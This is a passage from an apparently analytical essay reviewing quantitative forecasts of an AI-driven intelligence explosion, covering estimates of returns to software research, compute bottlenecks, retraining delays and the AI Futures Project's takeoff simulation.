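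Three years of progress becomes more than a century in this calculation because it leaves out the rapid growth in researchers and chips that real companies have had. Without that growth, harder ideas would soon have slowed them down. The result resembles Kokotajlo and Lifland's 118 years only by coincidence, since the two calculations cover different amounts of progress. But it does show that a fairly cautious growth model, like *AI 2027*, produces a more than 100-fold speed-up over a frozen human workforce.

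### How much the formality is worth

One reader objected that the paper was far more formal than its evidence justified. The reader wrote that much of the estimate of the initial speed-up came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess, and that the paper didn't explain why better teaching material should be worth a factor of at most 300 rather than three thousand or three million. The reader argued that people who saw growth equations and a random simulation would assume the forecast had solid evidence behind it.

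Davidson replied that the simulation is only four lines of code. He said the paper is long because he and Houlden tried to estimate each input in several ways, and that writing the assumptions down precisely lets other people replace them. He pointed to the paper's many caveats and argued that it contained at least as much evidence as Yudkowsky's work or the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast. He agreed it was fair to say that the range for the limits of software should be much wider, with more weight on dramatic outcomes, and he dropped the word "exactly" from the paper's description of what it would estimate.

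Wider limits would mostly change the ten-year result. The three-year result depends more on the interviews and polls. To fit three years of progress into one through software alone, research has to average six times its old pace, and the median initial speed-up is only eightfold. Informal estimates from a handful of people can easily be wrong by a factor of two. If the initial speed-up is fourfold, the first year of the median run brings 2.4 years of progress instead of 4.4.

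Another reader pointed out that Davidson and Houlden count training data as software, although much recent progress came from using text that already existed on the internet. Adding more AI researchers can't uncover another supply of text that large. Davidson agreed that neglecting data was one of the model's biggest weaknesses. He thought AIs might make up for the shortage by writing lessons aimed at the skills they lack, which ordinary web pages teach badly.

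### Billions of extra workers

A constant p means that doubling the workforce speeds up research by the same proportion however large the workforce already is. In the median run, software doubles about 35 times in a year, which is equivalent to a 34-billion-fold increase in workers, on top of the initial 900-fold increase in labour.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) considers this extrapolation implausible. He imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Similarly, in AI research, each step of a training run has to wait for the one before, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating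 one another's work and combine their results.

Trammell proposes that research depends on whichever is scarcer, the workers or the methods for dividing up their work. One such method he cites is Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AIs work on one project. If the methods improve as fast as the workforce grows, the usual equation holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but still faster than the technology itself, progress accelerates, though less quickly. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate but can't make it keep rising. An r above 1 is then necessary for an explosion but not sufficient.

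Nobody has measured how fast these methods improve. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when the extra agents stop helping. He acknowledges that his objection is weaker against smarter AIs than against more numerous ones, and most of the 34 billion workers in the median run represent improvements in speed and ability. But that makes the result depend more on how the model converts ability into numbers of workers, which is one of its least certain parts.

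### The time around the loop

Toby Ord, a philosopher, raises a different problem in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The law of motion, like Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation, has no delays. In reality, each round of improvement takes time, because the AI has to find improvements, the company has to build them into a new AI, and the new AI has to start work. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

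If the generation time never falls below some minimum, AI can complete only a finite number of loops by any given date. Each loop adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by that date, however large the gains are. If the generation time halves with every loop, infinitely many loops fit into a finite period, and capability grows without limit within that period even if each loop adds only the same small amount. Yudkowsky's researchers are an example, because they run on the computers they speed up.

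So runaway growth, in the strict sense of reaching infinity by a fixed date, requires the generation time to shrink quickly towards zero. If successive generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the time shrinks too slowly, because those fractions add up to infinity. Ord thinks it very unlikely that companies could keep shortening the generation time indefinitely. An AI can take just seconds to rewrite the program that feeds it instructions, but it would soon exhaust the gains from doing only that, and training a new model takes months.

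With the growth model's medians, r fixed at 1.2 and no limit on software, the continuous equation reaches infinity after 11 months. If a new AI with all the improvements found so far takes over the research only once every three months, software instead doubles 5.3 times in the first quarter, then 6.0, 6.8 and 7.8 times in the next three. Progress still accelerates, but the year's total is about 26 doublings, or a little over three years of ordinary progress.

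Ord expects growth in an explosion to speed up while companies shorten the loop, settle at a fast but steady exponential rate when they can't shorten it any further, and finally level off as AI approaches some limit. He also warns that measurements over a limited period can't show whether growth is runaway, because that depends on how returns behave at every higher level of capability. This doesn't imply a slow takeoff, since a steady tenfold speed-up would still produce a decade of progress each year.

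Companies can shorten training by giving up some of the gains from better software. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can train an AI as smart as the last one in half the time. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calculates how much this slows acceleration. His median figures imply that software efficiency has to double about five times before research goes twice as fast. Retraining raises that to six, because one doubling is used to halve the training time, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The fastest takeoffs slow down the most. In an extreme scenario where one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the number to two.

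A simple spreadsheet model in the same note gives larger delays. It starts with an AI that took 100 days to train and divides the computing power equally between research and retraining.

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | Months to infinity, no retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
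| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

The 20% estimate assumes that companies will have gradually shortened their training runs as research sped up, while the spreadsheet assumes that runs will still be as long as today's when automation arrives. Davidson concludes that a software explosion would probably take at least ten months unless training runs are already much shorter when it begins, or companies can make large improvements without retraining. A ten-month minimum would be a bigger problem for the fast half of Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast than for the growth model's median. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulation, the chance of three years of progress in one year stayed at 57%. They assumed that training gets shorter as research speeds up and longer as it slows down, so adding retraining softens both the acceleration and the later slowdown.

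### When money drives the research

Takeoff is slower in *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its equation for software looks much like the one above:

growth rate of software = constant × S^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

The difference is in the last term, which is money instead of labour, so nothing in this equation changes when AI gets better at research. Better software can speed up software research only indirectly, when AI automates more jobs, the economy produces more, and some of the extra output goes into research. If λ were 0.5, making software progress ten times faster would take a hundred times the spending, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. In Davidson and Houlden's scenario, by contrast, the company's research labour increases 900-fold as soon as it switches the AIs on.

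Several other features of *GATE* slow down growth. Software improves more slowly as it nears its maximum, expanding the stock of chips quickly is disproportionately expensive, and automation is gradual. *GATE* takes its treatment of automation from Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, which introduced the "FLOP gap", the difference in effective compute between AI that starts to affect the economy noticeably and AI that can do every task. If the gap is a factor of 10,000, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another quarter of the tasks that were left at the start.

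Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model includes spending on chips and research into better hardware as well as software, and allows for AI that can do only part of the work. Davidson and Houlden's model leaves out hardware growth and, in its main version, the period of partial automation, to treat software progress after full automation in more detail. They also ran a version in which the speed-up builds over five years. Three years of progress in one year was about as likely as before, at 59%, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%. They attribute this to assuming a higher r and a greater distance to the limits for the earlier starting point.

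*GATE* leaves investment decisions to an imaginary planner who knows how automation will unfold and takes account of everyone who benefits from research. This would tend to produce more spending than real companies choose, and so faster progress. But *GATE*'s takeoff is slow mainly because it leaves AI out of the research workforce, so it isn't evidence that AI researchers would speed things up only a little. The paper says that omitting AI's effect on research in the wider economy may make its growth estimates too conservative.

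Explosive growth returns when AI labour and money are in the same model. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines a loop in which research in one field helps research in others with a loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas, so software research with r below 1 could still take off with help from the rest of the economy. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Ord's argument also applies to this six-year estimate, because the loops through factories and chip plants are among the hardest to shorten.

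## Historical data on algorithms and computing power

The growth models depend on two features of AI research that past data might reveal. One is r, the returns to software research, which must exceed 1 for self-improvement on fixed hardware to accelerate. The other is how far researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by thinking harder. Both are hard to measure because AI companies hired more researchers, bought more chips and found better algorithms at the same time, which makes the researchers' share of the progress unclear.

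### Estimating r

The usual measure of software progress is how fast it reduces the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Research effort is harder to observe, so economists count researchers or published papers. If software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. For example, if efficiency doubles every year and effort doubles every two years, r is 2.

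Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) collects estimates of this kind, most of them by the research organisation Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (solving logic problems) | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (90% interval 0.8 to 2.4) |
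| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Eth and Davidson give the most weight to computer vision, which they consider the most relevant to leading AI systems. They also make a rough estimate of 4 for algorithms in general, by comparing a typical improvement of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Few programmers work on improving algorithms, though, so this estimate is much less reliable than the others.

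Ho and Whitfill, two Epoch researchers, added language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They measured research effort by counting papers and found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for vision, reinforcement learning and language, with language the highest. The uncertainty was large, and they acknowledged flaws in the data. A count of language-processing papers misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the transformer's residual connections, which were heavily inspired by work in computer vision. If the wider field grew more slowly than the part they counted, the true r is higher.

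Their other method uses the staff and computing power of one company, OpenAI, between 2022 and 2025:

r = software growth / (compute share × compute growth + labour share × staff growth)

The shares are fractions of research spending. In 2024, OpenAI budgeted $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which makes the compute share 59%. Counting only research staff and including their equity raises it to about 75%, so Ho and Whitfill used the midpoint, 67%. Each year, compute grew by a factor of 3.7 (1.3 in natural log units), staff by 2.3 (0.85) and software efficiency by 3 (1.1). In log units, research effort therefore grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15 a year. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r just below 1.

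Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, made the same calculation with rounder numbers. They assumed that efficiency, staff and experiment compute all triple each year, which puts r exactly at the threshold of 1. They don't know how AI companies divide their research spending, and the division is changing quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding AIs internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than in 2024, so it is risky to combine new data on progress with old data on effort.

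Neither the paper counts nor the OpenAI calculation includes the billions of dollars that OpenAI and Anthropic spend on training data. If this spending has grown faster than the number of researchers and chips, these estimates of r are too high.

### How fast software improves

An r of 1 in these calculations depends on software efficiency tripling each year. The tripling estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers only pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Recalculated with newer data, the 95% interval for the yearly increase runs from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 64.

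Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviews the later estimates, whose central values run from 3× to 20× a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which combines many tests into one scale of ability, gives 6×, 10× or 20× depending on the statistical method.

The simplest method is to choose a level of ability, find the models that reached it with the least compute at different dates, and draw a line through them. There are few such models, so one unusual pair can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

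The alternative is to fit a formula that expresses ability as a function of compute and time. This uses more of the data but needs stronger assumptions. Ho's 2024 paper assumed that every company had equally good software at any given date, which he now calls clearly false. Another researcher has argued that correcting this might lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

Ho's best guess, including the later stages of training, is a 10-fold improvement per year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He cautions that these numbers are rough. A simpler check gives a lower figure of about 2.5-fold per year. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining performance 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

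The next table converts these rates into r, assuming as Cunningham and colleagues do that research effort triples each year.

| Software progress per year | r |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.6 |
| 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| 3 times | 1.0 |
| 10 times | 2.1 |
| 50 times | 3.6 |

Ho's interval for the rate of progress thus gives a range for r of 0.6 to 3.6, almost the same as the 0.4 to 3.6 that Davidson and Houlden used in their growth model. Narrowing this range first requires a better measurement of software progress.

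### How far labour can replace experiments

An r calculated from total research effort can't be applied directly to a takeoff on fixed hardware, because only part of that effort would grow. The company would have many more researchers but no more chips for their experiments. Multiplying r by the weight on labour corrects for this in the Cobb-Douglas formula, where extra labour always helps to some extent. Ho and Whitfill put that weight at about a third, since two thirds of the spending goes on compute. The correction brings all of their estimates of r below 1.

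Ho and Whitfill's correction lowers their range for r from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, at which progress fades. This reverses a conclusion that Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) draw in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, where they cite the uncorrected range as evidence that diminishing returns wouldn't prevent an explosion. They calculate that with such an r, and no other bottleneck, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, reasonably treat compute as a separate question on which the evidence is mixed.

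The result is sensitive to the weight on labour. With a weight of a third, r has to be above 3 before the correction, so if effort triples each year, software must improve more than 27-fold a year. With a weight of a half, which Davidson and Houlden use, r has to be above 2 and software must improve more than ninefold. Ho's best guess of tenfold falls between the two. Davidson and Houlden count gains in ability as well as in numbers, which doubles r and would bring it back above the threshold even with the lower weight. Each of these choices is defensible, and the past data can't show which is right.

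The correction still assumes that labour can replace compute at the rate the Cobb-Douglas formula implies. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure that rate using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their data included estimates of staff numbers, wages, compute and chip rental prices.

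Their method relies on changes in relative prices. Computing power has become much cheaper compared with researchers' time. If companies can easily substitute one for the other, they should buy much more compute per researcher. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. The two inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a fixed supply of chips caps the speed-up.

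Whitfill and Wu found an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1. They then assumed that researchers can only learn what they need from experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and measured compute by how many of those experiments a company can afford. That number doesn't grow when experiments and training runs expand together. With this measure, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace large experiments at all.

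| What counts as compute | What happened to its price | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Computing operations | Fell sharply relative to wages | 2.58 |
| Experiments as large as the biggest training runs | Rose faster than wages | −0.10 |

The two estimates differ because they are based on different explanations for why wages became a smaller share of research spending. If compute was getting cheaper, companies must have been replacing people with it. If large experiments were getting more expensive, companies must have spent a growing share of their money on them because they had no good alternative.

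The second estimate is less reliable than the first. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run the same every year, so the data can't show how companies responded when it changed. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. Epoch later estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other runs that didn't directly produce a released model. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimate if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

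Taken literally, an elasticity of zero would also mean that companies which multiplied their staff while running the same number of large experiments gained nothing from most of the new hires. Leading companies evidently don't believe this, since their staff numbers have been growing two- to threefold a year. The first estimate also has a problem, because adding the size of training runs to the calculation completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

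If the elasticity is above 1, the shortage of chips stops mattering to a takeoff in the long run, and acceleration depends only on r before the correction for compute. If the elasticity is below 1, progress could accelerate indefinitely only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. In that case human researchers would produce an explosion without AI help, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

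In Forethought's paper on compute bottlenecks, Davidson quotes Epoch's earlier argument that if labour and compute are complements, a software-driven acceleration lasts only until compute runs short. Epoch wrote that it knew of no good estimate of when that would happen. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

Researchers' ability to learn from small experiments may matter more than the elasticity. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a company that can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many. A constant thousandfold gain would not change their estimate, because it would apply equally to every year. But if AI researchers got steadily better at extrapolating from small runs, they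 could run more experiments on the same chips. However, a researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 has said that many ideas that look good at small scale fail at large scale.

Ho and Whitfill think that more statistical analysis of existing data will add little. They propose experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents as the researchers to save money. An even cheaper option is for a company to ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. This would improve on Kokotajlo and Lifland's small poll about working with less compute.

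### Gains that grow with scale

Most estimates of software progress assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every size of model. A method that halves the compute needed to train a small model should also halve the compute needed to train a large one. On a chart of ability against compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, each improvement moves the line to the left without changing its slope.

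*Algorithmic progress in language models* tested this assumption by letting the slope change over time. The fitted changes were tiny, and a version in which all progress came from changes in slope predicted about as well as a version with no progress. Ho and his co-authors concluded that the effect was negligible and left it out of their main model. But larger models also tend to be newer, so it is hard to separate the effect of scale from the effect of time using past data.

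In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained models with old and new methods at several sizes. They compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the design language researchers mostly used before transformers. The transformer was 6.3 times more efficient with about 10¹⁵ computing operations and 26 times more efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating these trends to 10²³ operations, roughly the scale of leading models in their data, gives an efficiency gain of more than 20,000 times.

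Nearly all of that gain comes from the switch to the transformer and the discovery, known as Chinchilla scaling, that developers should train smaller models on more data than they had been. The other innovations studied added little, and their benefits didn't grow with scale. Much of what looked like a steady flow of discoveries may therefore have been the growing benefit of these two older ones as companies bought more chips.

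The measured rate of progress depends on model size. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result for pretraining as 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the frontier. If research effort tripled each year, r would be about 0.4 at small scale and 0.8 at the frontier.

The 20,000-fold figure is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, whose largest training runs used under 10¹⁸ operations (under 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs). It assumes that the lines stay straight while compute grows by at least another factor of 100,000. The study also relied on other publications to estimate the gains from better data, and it left out the later stages of training.

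Better data may explain much of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues leave unexplained. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, have fairly similar designs, yet if efficiency had improved tenfold each year, the later model would be a million times more efficient. Since GPT-2, developers have moved from raw web text to carefully filtered text and examples written by other AIs. They also train small models to imitate larger ones, a method called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Ho isn't sure that better data and scale together account for all the measured progress, partly because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast rates.

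### Old performance or new performance

Scale also helps explain why informed people can look at the same history and believe that r is 4 or about 1. Kokotajlo and Lifland distinguished how much less compute it now takes to match an old model from how much more compute the old methods would need to match a new one. The two would be the same if every improvement saved the same proportion of compute at every scale.

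Switching from the LSTM to the modern transformer increased efficiency by a factor of 6.3 at about 10¹⁵ operations, or less than three doublings. At 10²³ operations, by extrapolation, it increased efficiency by a factor of more than 20,000, or about 14 doublings. The research effort was the same in both cases, so the estimate of r is more than five times higher when it is based on the larger models.

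Distillation, by contrast, lets a company achieve an existing level of ability with much less compute but, as Ho notes, doesn't let it reach a higher level with the compute it already has. During a takeoff, that kind of progress would provide more copies of an AI without making them smarter.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's r of 4, which follows from their first human-only guess, includes the full effect of new abilities. Eth and Davidson start from the efficiency data, which give an r of around 1.4. They raise this by up to a factor of two because better training combines with separate improvements, such as faster running and better prompting, and by up to another factor of two for abilities not reflected in efficiency data. This gives a range of 1 to 4, with a midpoint of 2 on a logarithmic scale.

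They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a takeoff on fixed hardware, because past researchers had more compute for experiments every year and could try new, easy improvements with each generation of hardware. Davidson had reasoned similarly in an earlier online discussion, arriving at about 3 after allowing for the growth in compute, then reducing the figure again because the amount of hardware would stop growing. The median of 1.2 that he and Houlden later used is close to the middle of the lowered range.

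The difference between 4 and 2 depends mostly on how much credit to give for new abilities, and the difference between 2 and 1.2 comes mostly from fixed hardware. Neither adjustment is based on measurement. The factors of two are round numbers, and Eth and Davidson describe their result as highly uncertain. An r of 4 isn't outlandish compared with other technology, since Davidson's estimates for computer hardware are between 5 and 7, though he thinks they may be somewhat too high.

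It may not make sense to combine the two kinds of progress in one number. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses separate numbers for two effects of better technology, which are increasing the research that AI does with each unit of compute and shrinking the share of tasks that only humans can do. In its model, research needs every task, so whichever kind of progress lags behind holds back the whole, and even great gains in efficiency can't make up for an AI that is slow to learn the remaining human tasks. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of experiment compute, so it gives a reason for a slower takeoff in addition to the one that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

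### Progress on a fixed stock of chips

In the human-only thought experiment, training compute can't grow. If much of past software progress came from applying the same algorithms at larger scale, that part of the progress would stop.

Between the two scales that Gundlach and colleagues tested, the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew about 2.6-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. Training compute has recently grown four- to fivefold a year. If the advantage kept growing with compute at the same rate, a rough calculation suggests it would nearly double every year without any new algorithmic discoveries. Ho calculates that the whole gain over LSTMs at 10²³ operations amounts to 2.23 times a year, so growth in compute could account for most of it.

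This would make a human-only time too short if a forecaster based it on the past rate of software progress. Suppose three quarters of the measured progress would disappear once the company stopped adding chips. Every human-only time derived from it would then be four times too short, and correcting this would lengthen Kokotajlo and Lifland's median takeoff from about ten months to about 3.4 years. Their times are partly intuitive and may already allow for this, but Kokotajlo and Lifland don't mention it. Thinking faster wouldn't replace the lost progress, because that progress depended on adding chips rather than on thinking.

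Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version in an appendix. In the usual model, ability depends on algorithms multiplied by training compute, so better algorithms always help. In the alternative they describe, algorithms help only up to a limit set by the amount of training compute. Once AI researchers have found all the algorithms that the company's chips can use, further discoveries don't help until the company buys more chips. A takeoff on fixed hardware would then stop, whatever the value of r.

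Gundlach and colleagues add that a limit on compute might slow the discovery of new algorithms as well as the use of existing ones. For example, a company that never went beyond GPT-2's scale would have had little reason to pursue reasoning models.

But progress on fixed hardware is still possible when gains depend on scale, because the company's stock of chips at the start of a takeoff would be fixed but very large. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that, in this case, ability at a fixed compute budget can improve much more if the budget is large than if it is small. A new design that improved on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM would immediately be worth an enormous amount to such a company. Ho suspects that more such designs are hard to find, since otherwise people would have found them already, but concedes that a data centre full of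 geniuses might do better.

Cunningham and colleagues also raise the possibility that researchers found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were looking for them. AI companies expected to have several times more compute each year, so they had good reason to prefer ideas that would become more useful as compute grew. With a fixed amount of compute, they would look for ideas that suited that amount. The cost of matching GPT-2 fell 700-fold over seven years, which shows that a fixed and fairly modest level of performance can keep getting cheaper to reach, although many of the methods probably came from work on larger models.

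In February 2026, Ho observed that AI had improved over the previous year even though training compute had grown little, and he thought better data was the more likely explanation. If AIs can write their own practice problems and check the answers, this kind of progress might continue on a fixed stock of chips. But that year didn't test what happens when hardware is frozen, because total spending on compute kept rising. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *Our latest work* that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

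After his review, Ho thought a software intelligence explosion was less likely than he had before. The faster rate of progress raises r, but he gives more weight to the possibility that much of the progress came from growing compute. He still expects automation to speed up AI research. He gives about a 15% chance that software efficiency would improve 100,000-fold in a year, which would ordinarily take five years at his best-guess rate.

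## An integrated simulation: the AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its estimates of human-only timelines with a simulation, the AI Futures Model. It simulates research at the leading AI company from the 2010s through the automation of coding and then of research, up to the limits of intelligence. The company's staff, experiment compute and training compute change over time, whereas the 2025 takeoff forecast held them constant.

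### Three stages and one loop

The AI Futures Project divides the simulation into three stages. The first ends with the automated coder, an AI that could replace all the company's coders while running on 5% of the company's computing power. This milestone is easier than the superhuman coder, because the AI only has to match the existing coders, not a workforce 30 times as fast and 30 times as large. The second stage ends with an AI whose research taste equals that of the company's best researcher. The group still calls this a superhuman AI researcher, but has dropped the thirtyfold requirements for it as well. In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

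The same equations apply in every stage, and they form a loop. Effective compute determines the share of coding that AI can do and how good its research taste is. Coding labour and experiment compute determine how many experiments the company runs. Multiplying that number by research taste gives research effort, which accumulates into what Lifland, on AXRP, called the research stock. A larger stock makes software more efficient, which raises effective compute again. Growth in training compute also raises effective compute.

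Diminishing returns enter this loop in three places. First, the effective labour of coders working in parallel grows only as the square root of their number. Second, coding labour and experiment compute combine through a CES formula with an elasticity of about 0.87, so adding coding labour alone can raise the pace only up to a limit. Lifland's figure for that limit was about 15 times the normal pace, but the forecasters' 90% interval runs from 2 to 201. Third, as software improves, each further gain takes more research.

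The first two limits don't apply to research taste, because it multiplies the value of every experiment. The forecasters therefore expect research taste to drive any very fast takeoff.

### The test for acceleration from taste alone

Three estimates determine whether better taste could make progress accelerate without more chips or better coding.

The first is how much more a top researcher gets from each experiment than a median one. Lifland's median estimate, based mainly on surveys, was 3.7 times as much. The second is how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows. The forecasters had no direct data on this, so they looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range at other tasks. Lifland's median values for the two imply that each doubling of effective compute adds 0.248 doublings of taste. AI would then need about 200 times more effective compute to go from a median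 researcher's taste to a top researcher's.

The third estimate is how fast ideas get harder to find. The forecasters chose it so that the simulated past matches the real one. In Lifland's median case, the research stock has to double 0.315 times for each doubling of software efficiency.

Now suppose that taste is the only thing improving. For research to go twice as fast, software efficiency has to double about four times (1/0.248). That requires the research stock to grow by a factor of 2^(0.315/0.248), or about 2.4. The next doubling of the pace requires another 2.4-fold increase, which takes 2.4 times as much research as the last one did. Research is now going twice as fast, so it takes 2.4/2, or 1.2, times as long. This ratio of each doubling time to the one before is called b:

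b = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

If b is below 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. This is the same threshold as r = 1. A b of 1.2 corresponds to an r of about 0.8. The 2025 takeoff forecast had a b of about 0.7, and the median r in Davidson and Houlden's growth model corresponds to a b of about 0.9. In the new model b can't fall below 0.5, because even if ideas never got harder to find, doubling the pace would only halve the time to the next doubling.

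Lifland's median case therefore went from clear acceleration to a gradual slowdown. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the change to the second estimate, how fast taste improves. The 2025 forecast had already included an explicit estimate of the gap between researchers, and the group thinks its new estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find is fairly aggressive. The uncertainty is large, with b below 1 in 38% of runs and below 0.7 in 17%.

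How much this matters depends on how far the AI has to go. The next table assumes that the first doubling of the pace takes one month and that b stays constant.

| b | Length of sixth doubling, in months | Time for 6 doublings | Time for 12 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 2.9 months | 3.3 months |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 2.5 | 9.9 months | 40 months |

Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected the progress multiplier to rise by roughly six doublings between the superhuman researcher and superintelligence. Raising b from 0.7 to 1.2 makes takeoff a little over three times longer if it takes six doublings, and 12 times longer if it takes twelve. So a takeoff can fail the taste-only test and still be quick if the first doubling is quick and superintelligence isn't too many doublings away.

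### The chance of a fast takeoff

In the 2025 forecast, half of the runs went from the superhuman coder to superintelligence within about a year. In the new model, 38% of runs are that fast. The share of runs with b below 1 is also 38%, but this is a coincidence. Counting from the automated coder, which comes earlier, 26% of runs with Lifland's parameters reach superintelligence within one year and 43% within three, and the median run takes about five years.

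Lifland's own forecast is faster than his model's. He gives a 30% chance of superintelligence within one year of the automated coder and 60% within three, with a median of two years. He expects a faster takeoff mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. These take longer to speed up than software, but he thinks even a year might be enough for them to matter. He also expects companies with abundant AI labour to switch to kinds of research that need fewer experiments. He thinks unknown errors in the model probably make its takeoff too fast, but that these two reasons for a faster takeoff outweigh them.

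According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland put the automated coder about 1.5 years later than the model did. He put TED-AI, the group's term for AI that matches the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, about 1.5 years earlier. Together, these adjustments shortened the gap between the two medians by about three years. His reasons seem sound to me, but nobody has calculated how much they should shorten the gap, so the two-year median is still partly an intuition.

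Kokotajlo also shifts the model's takeoff forecast towards faster speeds. He wrote in December 2025 that he didn't trust the model much about when AI would automate coding, and trusted it even less about takeoff. One of his concerns was that the model treats experiment compute as the constraint and might leave out limits on how fast a sequence of steps can go. He expected little new evidence about takeoff speeds during 2026, and thought settling how to model takeoff mattered more than measuring the inputs better.

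### Why growing compute makes very slow takeoffs rarer

If hardware is fixed and b is above 1, there is no limit to how slow progress can get, which is why the 2025 forecast included takeoffs lasting more than a thousand years. If the company keeps adding chips, the AI can run more experiments, and larger training runs improve its taste even when nobody finds a better algorithm.

A rough calculation with Lifland's median numbers shows how much this helps. Suppose training compute doubles every year. Better taste then keeps raising research effort, and progress settles at the rate where the extra effort offsets the growing difficulty of ideas. Software efficiency doubles 3.7 times (0.248/(0.315 − 0.248)) for each doubling of training compute. Adding the compute itself gives 4.7 doublings of effective compute a year, so taste doubles about every ten months, and six doublings take about five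 years. Without new chips, each doubling of taste would take 20% longer than the last, and progress would slow towards zero. The calculation leaves out the extra experiments, which would speed up progress further.

The AI Futures Project calls the new forecast less "binary" because very fast and very slow takeoffs are both less likely than before. After what it describes as a shallow investigation, it credits this mainly to growing compute. That explains only why very slow takeoffs became less likely, since extra chips can't slow a takeoff down. Very fast takeoffs became less likely for other reasons, chiefly the lower estimate of how quickly taste improves. The group thinks the model still makes takeoffs of more than ten years too likely, since AI would probably speed up chip production.

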